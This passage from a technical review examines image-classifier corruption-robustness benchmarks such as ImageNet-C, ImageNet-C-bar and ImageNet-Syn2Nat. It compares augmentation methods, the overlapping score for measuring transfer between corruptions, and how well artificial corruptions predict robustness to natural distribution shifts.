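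$$D=\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}$$

A low value means the feature is stable. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features fell from the early layers to the later ones. When the researchers switched off half of the filters in the first stage, the network lost less accuracy under corruption if they kept the stable half.

Their training method has three steps:

1. After each of the first five epochs (passes through the training images), compare the first-stage features of clean and corrupted images. Remember the set of filters with the best score, which rewards similar features and also favours later epochs.
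2. Keep the most stable half of these filters. Replace the other half with rearranged copies of the stable ones, made by shuffling their channels and then flipping or transposing them.
3. Freeze the new first stage and train the rest of the network as usual.

The table gives the mCE with and without the method. Lower is better.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C, without | ImageNet-C, with | ImageNet-C-bar, without | ImageNet-C-bar, with |
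|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 84.6 | 81.1 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 67.7 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-50, label smoothing | 75.2 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 71.7 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
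| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 86.1 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 53.6 | 50.7 | 53.1 | 50.1 |

TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen image operation at a random strength. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less certain answers.

AlexNet scores exactly 100.0 on both sets, so Yang and colleagues evidently divided each error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. With this scaling, an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE is 2.7 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar, although its raw error is almost the same on both sets. The change within each set is therefore more informative than the gap between them.

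The paper and its appendix report results for 28 combinations of network and training on the full ImageNet. All 28 improved on ImageNet-C, by an average of 3.3 points. On ImageNet-C-bar the average improvement was only 0.7 points, and ten combinations got worse. The difference between the two benchmarks was largest for the eight ResNet-50s that already used an augmentation method or label smoothing. They improved by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C but got 0.2 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar.

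Small changes in a single row may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 eight times with different random seeds, its accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. So the rise from 74.8 to 75.4 with AugMix is weak evidence that the method does harm, but the averages are good evidence that it helps much less on the dissimilar set.

This difference is not visible in the paper's headline figure, which averages four benchmarks, two of which use the ImageNet-C corruptions. For AugMix, that average improves by 2.5 points. The plain ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images also falls, from 75.7% to 74.5%.

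### Could similarity explain the pattern?

To choose the stable filters, Yang and colleagues corrupt images with contrast changes and noise, both of which resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. The network never trains on these images, but keeping the filters that react least to noise could still prepare it for noise in particular. This is an inference that the paper does not test.

The results for individual corruptions partly support it. The ResNet-50 with the modern recipe improved by about 11 points on each of the three noise corruptions, compared with an average of 5.0 across all 15. It improved by only 0.4 points on contrast, so the contrast changes seem to have mattered little. Its largest improvement was 26.0 points on pixelation, while it got almost 4 points worse on both fog and brightness. Yin and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained with Gaussian noise, which suggests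 that the selected filters rely less on fine detail.

Other results suggest that similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions doesn't fully explain the gains. With a ResNet-18, selecting filters with contrast and noise gave an accuracy of 34.9% on ImageNet-C, against 32.9% for the baseline. RandAugment, which adds no noise, did nearly as well at 34.7%. Some networks also gained more on the dissimilar set than on the standard one. VGG19 improved by 3.5 points on the dissimilar set and 1.9 on ImageNet-C. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, a small vision transformer improved by 2.2 points on the dissimilar set and 0.1 on the standard one. EfficientFormer, another transformer design, improved by 2.9 points on the dissimilar set and got worse on the standard one.

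Similarity may therefore explain part of the pattern in ResNets, but not the differences between architectures. Selecting the filters with stripes or blotchy noise instead would test the similarity explanation directly. If similarity is the cause, the advantage should shift towards ImageNet-C-bar.

### Modern recipes and architectures

The modern recipe in the table is a standard one from PyTorch, a neural network library. It trains most of these networks for 600 epochs instead of 90 and combines TrivialAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing and label smoothing. Used without Suppress and Diversify, it lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. ResNeXt-50, a related design, improved by 9.7 and 12.2 points, and MobileNetV2 by 0.1 and 4.4.

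All three networks gained more on the dissimilar corruptions, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. Part of the improvement comes from better accuracy in general, since the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images also rose, from 75.7% to 80.7%. But the techniques in the training recipe differ in how well their gains carry over to the dissimilar corruptions. On its own, TrivialAugment improved the ResNet-50 by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup improved it by 5.0 and 8.0 points, and CutMix made no difference on ImageNet-C but improved the ImageNet-C-bar score by 3.0.

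One possible reason is that mixup and CutMix put parts of one photograph over another. Several corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar also put something over the picture, such as squares, stripes or bursts of light. The 2021 search ignored training augmentations, so some augmentations may well resemble the new set more than the old one. Measuring the MSD from mixup to each corruption would help settle this.

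ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, scores 53.6 on ImageNet-C and 53.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues don't report results for it with the older training recipe, so its low scores could come from its design or its training.

Scores on the two sets are also close for many other architectures. Wang and colleagues tested 32 networks trained on ImageNet and calculated the mCE relative to a ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet. Each network's two scores were within about 2 points of each other. Swin-L, a large transformer, scored 81.8 on ImageNet-C and 80.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, and a ResNet-50 scored 91.2 and 92.6. All the ResNets, ResNeXts and DenseNets did slightly worse on the dissimilar set, while all the Swin, MViT and MaxViT transformers did slightly better.

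This survey reports an mCE of 84.4 for ConvNeXt-B relative to ResNet-18, whereas the figures from Yang and colleagues imply about 63. Different trained versions of the network may explain some of the gap. It is therefore safer to compare a network's two scores within the survey than to compare either with a score from another paper.

### Stylised synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combine three kinds of augmentation. They replace about half of the training photographs with images generated by a diffusion model, repaint some of the images in the style of a painting, and apply TrivialAugment.

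The repainting works on the features of an image inside a network. For a content image with features c and a painting with features s, it calculates

$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the image. The formula replaces the photograph's μ and σ with the painting's, and a second network turns the result back into an image. This mostly changes colours and textures. The researchers think it helps because generated images have realistic shapes but flawed textures, which the painting's style replaces.

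They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images. The table gives the percentage of corrupted images that a WideResNet-28-4 classified correctly. "Standard" means the 15 usual corruptions, and "dissimilar" means the corresponding C-bar set.

| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, dissimilar | TinyImageNet, standard | TinyImageNet, dissimilar |
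|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.6 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 84.3 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 91.7 | 86.1 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| Synthetic images only | 72.8 | 74.8 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Full method | 91.4 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

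The full method keeps 79% of its gain on CIFAR-10, 65% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on TinyImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, it does about as well as the best combination of simpler augmentations in the table. On TinyImageNet, it does better by 9.0 points on the standard corruptions and 5.8 on the dissimilar ones.

Some of the TinyImageNet improvement may come from additional data, because the generator for that dataset was trained on ImageNet, which contains far more photographs. Accuracy also rose by 11.1 points on clean images, compared with 13.7 points on the dissimilar set.

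Mixup and CutMix again raised accuracy more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones, this time on all three datasets. As the similarity account predicts, noise helped more on the standard corruptions, even though Siedel and colleagues trained without any of the noise types in the test sets. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to random erasing raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the standard corruptions and 3.6 points on the dissimilar ones.

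Training for 600 epochs instead of 300, with some extra augmentation on the CIFAR datasets, raised the scores on the dissimilar sets to 88.4%, 64.3% and 45.9%. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, so it is slightly higher than a typical run's.

### Is ImageNet-C-bar still a hidden test?

A hidden test is one that developers have not used to make any choices. ImageNet-C-bar was close to this in 2021, because the augmentation methods tested on it were older than the benchmark. Its corruptions are now public, so a researcher can try several versions of a method on them and publish the one with the best score, even without training on them.

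Even this indirect use inflates scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten methods are equally good on unfamiliar corruptions in general, but the benchmark's corruptions suit some methods more than others, which shifts each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring method would then look, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. Removing this advantage would require testing on new corruptions, because additional training runs would still be scored on the same ones.

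There is little sign so far that researchers have tuned their methods heavily on ImageNet-C-bar. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that most studies of networks trained on ImageNet tested robustness only on ImageNet-C, which has probably helped keep ImageNet-C-bar useful as a test of unfamiliar corruptions. Yang and colleagues compared versions of their method on ImageNet-C and on a set that applies the same 15 corruptions to new photographs, but reported no such comparison on ImageNet-C-bar. Their weaker results on ImageNet-C-bar are therefore a more believable estimate of how their method handles unfamiliar corruptions.

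ImageNet-C-bar is therefore still useful as a second test, particularly for methods developed without it. But it is no longer hidden, and a small lead on it is weak evidence that a method is better unless the developers explain how they chose the final version.

### Separate corruptions for validation and testing

Mintun and colleagues proposed a more lasting solution in 2021. They suggested thinking of augmentations as training data and corruptions as test data. Researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose between versions using validation data, and measure the result on test data not used in either step. For corruptions, this means using separate validation and test sets with dissimilar corruptions.

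Testing whether a method handles unfamiliar corruptions requires corruptions that weren't used to tune it, as well as new photographs. If a researcher tunes a method on foggy training photographs and then tests it on foggy test photographs, the method has already been tuned for fog. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to those in its test set to solve this problem.

The newer papers follow parts of this proposal:

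- Yang and colleagues state that they used all their benchmarks only for testing. They did not train on them, but they did use ImageNet-C scores to compare design choices, such as which filters to keep and which images to select them with. In effect, ImageNet-C was their validation set and ImageNet-C-bar came closer to being a test set.
- Siedel and colleagues tuned their method on 20% of the training images, so they kept the test photographs separate. They don't name the corruptions they used to measure robustness at that stage, which leaves open whether the test corruptions influenced the tuning. They also warn that the image generator had learned from the same photographs, which made the validation scores too high, and they call for separate validation images.
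- Modas and colleagues set the strength of PRIME's transformations by eye, keeping them as strong as possible while the content stayed recognisable. This avoids tuning on a benchmark, although it relies on personal judgement.
- *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* takes the strictest approach to validation, using only clean images and keeping corruptions for the final test. The drawback is that clean accuracy may be a poor guide to robustness.

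None of these four papers uses a validation set of corruptions chosen to be dissimilar from the test set. Researchers could do a simple version of this without new data by making every choice on ImageNet-C and testing on ImageNet-C-bar only once, at the end. They would have to report that result even if it was disappointing.

Repeating this for many papers would still make the test less informative, because each published score influences which methods other researchers build on. Researchers would need new test corruptions from time to time. The 20 unused candidates from 2021 were closer to ImageNet-C than the ones chosen, so a good replacement would probably need a larger pool of candidates.

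## Can corruptions be selected by how robustness carries over between them?

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes comparing two corruptions by training a network on one and testing whether it handles the other better. It counts them as alike if training on either one improves robustness to the other, however different the images look.

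### The overlapping score

The robustness score of a network m on a corruption c is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones:

$$R_c^m=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the corruption costs the network no accuracy. To compare corruptions c1 and c2, the researchers train the same network three times. The standard version sees only clean images, m1 also sees images with c1, and m2 also sees images with c2. The overlapping score is

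$$O_{c1,c2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c2}^{m1}-R_{c2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c2}^{m2}-R_{c2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c1}^{m2}-R_{c1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c1}^{m1}-R_{c1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction is the gain on c2 from training on c1, as a share of the gain from training on c2 itself. The second is the same thing in the other direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robustness scores are:

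| Network | Score on c1 | Score on c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Trained on c1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Trained on c2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on c1 raises the score on c2 by 0.15, which is half of the 0.30 gained by training on c2 itself. Training on c2 raises the score on c1 by 0.10, which is a quarter of the 0.40 gained by training on c1 itself. The overlapping score is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375. A corruption compared with itself scores 1.

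Because the score is an average, it hides differences between the two directions. Fractions of 0.75 and 0 would also give 0.375, even though training on one of the corruptions would not improve robustness to the other. The score also replaces negative averages with zero, so corruptions that interfere with each other get the same score as corruptions that have no effect on each other.

Training on one corruption can make a classifier worse on others. *VITA* reports that a network trained on one corruption does extremely well on similar corruptions and very poorly on some others. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) found that gaining robustness to pixel-wise noise can do little for robustness to other kinds of corruption, or even reduce it, although training on combinations of such noise improved robustness to most of them.

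The overlapping score is also sensitive to chance differences between networks when a corruption is mild. If a standard network scores 0.95 on brightness and training on brightness raises this to 0.97, the denominator is only 0.02. A chance difference of 0.01 in another network's score then changes the fraction by 0.5 and the overlapping score by 0.25. Scores that involve mild corruptions therefore need several training runs to be reliable.

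### Which ImageNet-C corruptions overlap?

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions. They used 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and corrupted half of the images in each training batch. The two architectures gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped substantially.

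Yin and colleagues' frequency explanation predicts the overlap between noise and blur. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so a network that relies less on fine detail should cope better with both.

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, found similar groups with a third architecture, VGG-16, and a different dataset, TinyImageNet. They trained one network per corruption from a shared starting point and tested each on the other corruptions. They also compared the networks' weights. If v is the change in a network's weights during training, the signature of corruption c is

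$$\text{RWS}_c=v_c-P_{v_{\text{clean}}}(v_c)$$

The last term is the part of the change that points in the same direction as ordinary training on clean images. Subtracting it should leave mostly what the network learned about the corruption. Corruptions from the same family tended to have similar signatures, and the pattern of similarities resembled the pattern of accuracy gains. Cai and colleagues note that robustness to corruptions from different families may partly cancel out.

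### Why overlap makes a benchmark unbalanced

ImageNet-C gives each of its 15 corruptions equal weight. If eight of them respond to the same kind of training, that training improves results on more than half of the benchmark. A method that helps with changes in brightness raises the overall score much less. Laugros and colleagues call such a benchmark unbalanced.

They checked this with four published ResNet-50 networks. One group of test corruptions contained the eight with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation), and the other contained the remaining seven. The scores are errors relative to AlexNet, as in mCE, with changes from the standard network in brackets.

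| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 (−10) | 68 (−5) |
| AugMix | 66 (−15) | 65 (−8) |
| ANT | 60 (−21) | 68 (−5) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (−22) | 63 (−10) |

All four improved more on the overlapping group. The standard network had more room to improve there, but this explains little of the difference. ANT removed 26% of the relative error on the eight overlapping corruptions and 7% on the other seven. The gap was smaller for AugMix, at 19% and 11%.

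The imbalance can change which method looks best. ANT beats AugMix by 6 points on the eight overlapping corruptions and loses by 3 on the others. The eight make up 53% of ImageNet-C, so ANT scores higher overall. If they made up less than a third of the benchmark, AugMix would score higher.

A later benchmark gives some support for this. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses scene depth to make corruptions more realistic, for example by blurring only objects at certain distances. ANT did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the 3D corruptions.

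Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on the benchmark's purpose. A maker of cheap cameras might reasonably want noise and blur to count for more than half of the score. But ImageNet-C is meant to represent corruptions in general, and nobody chose its weights to match how often each kind occurs.

### Two corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover

The overlapping score can also reveal gaps in a benchmark. If a new corruption has no overlap with any corruption in the benchmark, a good benchmark score gives little reason to expect robustness to it. Laugros and colleagues tried various candidates, including rain, sheared images and reduced colour levels, and found two with no overlap with any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions:

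- Border replaces a strip 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the image with a single shade. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this hides between 17% and 64% of the picture.
- Obstruction covers a randomly placed square with a single shade. Its sides are 50 to 120 pixels long, so it hides between 5% and 29%.

The scores are again relative to AlexNet, and lower is better.

| Training | Border | Obstruction |
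|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both corruptions. DeepAugment, which had the best scores on ImageNet-C, did worst. The fourth network, AugMix, scored slightly better than the ResNet-50 on border and the same on obstruction, possibly because its geometric operations, like AutoAugment's, can leave empty areas in the image.

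These results closely match those of Mintun and colleagues on the checkerboard corruption, which also hides parts of the image. AugMix beat the baseline there too, and the other three did worse. Two quite different selection methods revealed the same weakness, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

However, many networks are now trained on images that are partly hidden. Random erasing, part of the modern PyTorch recipe, covers a rectangle in some training images, which closely resembles obstruction. A network trained this way should do better on obstruction, but that would not show that it is generally robust to corruptions unlike those in its training.

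### Building a balanced set

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any corruption already there. This would prevent redundancy, but the resulting benchmark could depend on which corruptions researchers consider first. Suppose A overlaps with both B and C, but B and C don't overlap with each other. Researchers who start with A would have to exclude B and C, but those who start with B could also add C.

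In a follow-up paper, the team used a less strict method. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, calculated the overlapping scores among 40 corruptions. Each corruption then had a list of 40 scores, and a clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar lists. The researchers increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group exceeded 0.5, which happened at six groups. Five of these were easy to interpret:

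- spatial transformations
- blurs
- changes in lighting
- fine-grained artefacts, such as noise
- colour distortions

The sixth was a mixture of corruptions that overlapped less with each other.

To test the groups, the team measured how much accuracy 21 existing networks of varying design, size and training lost under each corruption. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a group and 0.10 between groups. So groups found by training small ResNet-18s on 100 classes also described how these networks behaved on the full ImageNet validation set.

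To build a balanced benchmark, the team took the same number of corruptions from each group. The smallest group had three, so they could include 18 in total. Of the many possible sets, they published the one whose corruptions overlapped least within each group. They called it ImageNet-Syn2Nat and wanted its synthetic corruptions to predict robustness to natural changes.

The balance still depends on the original list of 40 corruptions and on the decision to stop at six groups. Laugros and colleagues expect that the mixed group would split into several more specific groups if the list were longer. Each of those groups would get as much weight as all the blurs together.

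### Feature distance or transfer?

Selecting corruptions by feature distance, as Mintun and colleagues did, requires much less training than using the overlapping score. Researchers need to train only one network, which takes about 20 hours on eight V100 graphics processors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They can then compare any number of new corruptions without further training, though corrupting the images still takes a lot of computing time.

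Computing the overlapping score requires training one network per corruption, plus a standard one. For ImageNet-C, training 30 networks took two weeks on one V100, or about 11 hours per network. Comparing the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with Mintun and colleagues' 30 candidates would require 46 networks, which would take about three weeks to train at that rate. Training 46 ResNet-50s on all of ImageNet would take about 38 days on eight V100s.

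Feature distance can show that a planned augmentation resembles a test corruption before anyone trains a network with that augmentation. The overlapping score can't, because it requires one network trained on the augmentation and another trained on the corruption. Testing existing networks on a new corruption can show whether their robustness carries over to it, but measuring how large the gain is relative to what is possible requires a network trained on that corruption.

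Both methods depend on the chosen network, and the checks so far are narrow. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave similar overlapping scores, but both are convolutional networks with shortcut connections. The check on feature distance also compared two convolutional networks. Transfer also depends on training settings, such as the corruption's severity and the share of training images that have it.

The two methods could disagree in several cases:

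- Feature distance let blue noise sample into ImageNet-C-bar. The overlapping score would probably have excluded it, because augmentations that help with ordinary noise also help greatly with this corruption.
- Noise and blur can change a network's features in different ways and still benefit from the same training. A set selected by feature distance might therefore include both, although robustness to one partly carries over to the other.
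- Mild and severe versions of the same corruption can be far apart in the feature space, but training on the severe version will probably still help with the mild one.

Transfer seems the better criterion for building a varied benchmark, since it directly measures whether a second corruption tests anything new. It is less suitable for testing whether augmentation generalises. If researchers choose new corruptions because training on the old ones doesn't help with them, methods that do well on the old ones should gain little on the new ones, partly because of how the corruptions were chosen. Mintun and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it uses only a network with default augmentation.

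Using both methods could keep most of their advantages: feature distance could reduce a large pool to, say, 15 candidates, and the overlapping score could then identify redundant ones. With the existing ImageNet-C networks and the smaller training setup, this would add about a week on one V100.

### Measuring redundancy without extra training

Researchers can also look for redundant corruptions by comparing how existing networks perform on them. An early example is *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. Its developers started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, avoiding ones that looked alike or lowered the tested models' performance in similar ways.

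*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* measured the correlation between a single network's errors under different corruptions. The network estimates the orientation of surfaces in a scene. The average correlation was 0.32 between two ordinary 2D corruptions, 0.28 between two 3D corruptions and 0.30 between a 2D and a 3D corruption. By this measure, the 3D set is only slightly less redundant than the 2D set. The paper acknowledges that its benchmark is not explicitly balanced, for example between noise and blur.

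*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested many object detectors on 15 2D and 10 3D corruptions and found that their average scores on the two sets were very strongly correlated. It suggests that future studies that only need to rank detectors could skip the 3D set, which takes longer to compute. But a detector that is more accurate in general will tend to do better on both sets, so a strong correlation between averages doesn't show that the individual corruptions test the same thing.

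*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) compared individual corruptions instead. It tested 26 models that estimate the number of people in a photograph, using 23 corruptions and four datasets. For each corruption, it listed how much each model's error rose on each dataset, then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of lists. Only one of the 253 pairs had a correlation above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90.

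The researchers' predefined families were only a rough guide to how robustness carries over between corruptions. The median correlation was 0.66 within families and 0.51 between them. The strongest correlation, 0.94, was between lens flare and haze, which belong to different families but can both make the picture look washed out.

Differences between the datasets probably explain part of these correlations. Averaged over all corruptions, errors rose by 50 to 189% on one dataset, where the models made few errors on clean images, and by only 9 to 40% on another. Mixing results from both makes any two corruptions look more alike. Calculating the correlations separately for each dataset would remove this effect.

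Hasan and Peng kept all the correlated corruptions. They argue that two corruptions can affect the same models and still have different causes and remedies, since haze is in the air and flare arises in the lens. One of the two might be enough for ranking models, but an engineer who wants to know why a particular camera system fails would need to test both.

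## Do artificial corruptions predict robustness to real-world changes?

Checkerboards and sparkles rarely appear on real photographs. One reason to test classifiers on them anyway, as ImageNet-C-bar does, is to see whether robustness extends to unfamiliar corruptions, and the corruptions don't have to be realistic for that. But this reasoning assumes that scores on artificial corruptions are some guide to performance on real ones. Researchers already disagreed about that in 2020, even for the more lifelike corruptions in ImageNet-C.

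### The disagreement of 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They tested several versions of ResNet-50 on these photographs and the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. All figures are error rates in percent.

| Training or design | Artificial blur | Real blur | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
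| Standard | 65 | 58.7 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | 46.2 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 24.2 |
| Added attention layers | 62 | 56.5 | 22.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 61 | 56.7 | 25.4 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 classes | 59 | 54.8 | 22.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 23.3 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 24.2 |

The networks rank in almost the same order on artificial and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.97, but the gains are much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each real-blur figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

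The same team found that augmentation helped with some other natural changes but not all. On ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. On photographs of shop fronts, a network trained on North American images had an error of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the error on French images only to 55.4%, and the other augmentation methods raised it.

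In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little, if at all, to most natural ones.

Part of the difference lies in how they define robustness. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they first work out what score to expect from an ordinary model. Using 78 models without special robustness training, they fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it beats this prediction:

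$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones. As a made-up example, suppose models with 80% accuracy on the standard images usually score 68% on the new ones. A model that scores 80% on the standard images and 71% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

For models with robustness training or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, though not always. One such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted from its accuracy on the original test set.

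The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns real blur, whereas ImageNetV2 contains new, ordinary photographs. Better general accuracy doesn't explain the blur result, since DeepAugment with AugMix had a slightly higher error on clean images than the standard network. Taori and colleagues found that this same combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Both teams therefore have evidence that artificial augmentation can help with some natural changes, and both found others where it does very little.

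An average over many corruptions can hide useful individual ones. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new datasets better than many other corruptions did. But models trained on either corruption gained little effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption that is useful for testing may not be useful for training.

### Could similarity explain both results?

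Mintun and colleagues suggested that robustness carries over from an artificial corruption to a real one when the two are perceptually similar. The two teams in 2020 used different artificial and real changes, so the artificial changes may have resembled the real ones more closely in one study than in the other.

This is plausible, since artificial blur looks a lot like real blur and nothing in ImageNet-C looks like a French shop front. But Mintun and colleagues did not study real corruptions, and an explanation like this is easy to fit to known results. A proper test would measure the distance between each artificial corruption and each real change, and check whether those distances predict how much robustness carries over.

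Their transform feature space can't do this with most natural test sets, because it compares features of the same image before and after a change, and a blurry photograph from Flickr, for example, has no sharp original to compare it with.

### Which mixtures of corruptions predict natural changes best?

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) built thousands of random benchmarks, rather than testing a single one, and looked for what the better predictors of natural robustness had in common.

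They started from the 40 corruptions that they had sorted into six categories with the overlapping score. They then made 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs, such as two categories with three corruptions each. For every benchmark, they measured how much accuracy each of 21 models lost, and calculated the correlation with the accuracy that the same models lost on five natural test sets:

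- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them
- ImageNet-R
- ImageNetV2
- ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of hand-drawn sketches
- ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

The table gives the average correlations. The last column gives the range for two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P consists of sequences of slightly altered images and measures how often a model changes its answer from one image to the next.

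| Natural test set | 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 3 categories, 2 each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.561–0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.437–0.565 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.733 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857–0.920 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807–0.823 |
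| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.511–0.641 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.650–0.702 |

The first three designs all have six corruptions, so the rise from 0.668 to 0.716 comes from covering more categories. With all six categories covered, adding a second corruption per category also raised the mean, from 0.716 to 0.740, and adding a third raised it to 0.748.

The balance between corruption categories also matters. Laugros and colleagues took benchmarks with two corruptions from each category and swapped some of them so that certain categories had more than others. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 for balanced benchmarks to 0.680 for the least balanced ones, in which seven of the 12 corruptions came from a single category.

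ImageNet-Syn2Nat, the team's published set of 18 corruptions, also has a mean of 0.748, higher than both existing benchmarks. But the existing benchmarks both predict results on ImageNetV2 better, and Laugros and colleagues leave the reason open. This may be because ImageNetV2 mostly tests ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that, for models without special robustness training, accuracy on the standard images predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A corruption benchmark whose scores closely follow ordinary accuracy would then predict results on ImageNetV2 well.

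This would also help explain why the correlations for ImageNetV2 are much higher here than the 0.24 in the earlier study. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of standard accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues state that their models were comparable on clean images, but those models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues measured clean errors of 46.2% and 17.8%, respectively, for networks of these two kinds.

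ImageNet-A has a related problem. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 get almost every image in it wrong. Such a model's drop in accuracy from clean images to ImageNet-A is therefore nearly equal to its accuracy on clean images, so among these weak models, those that do better on clean images look less robust.

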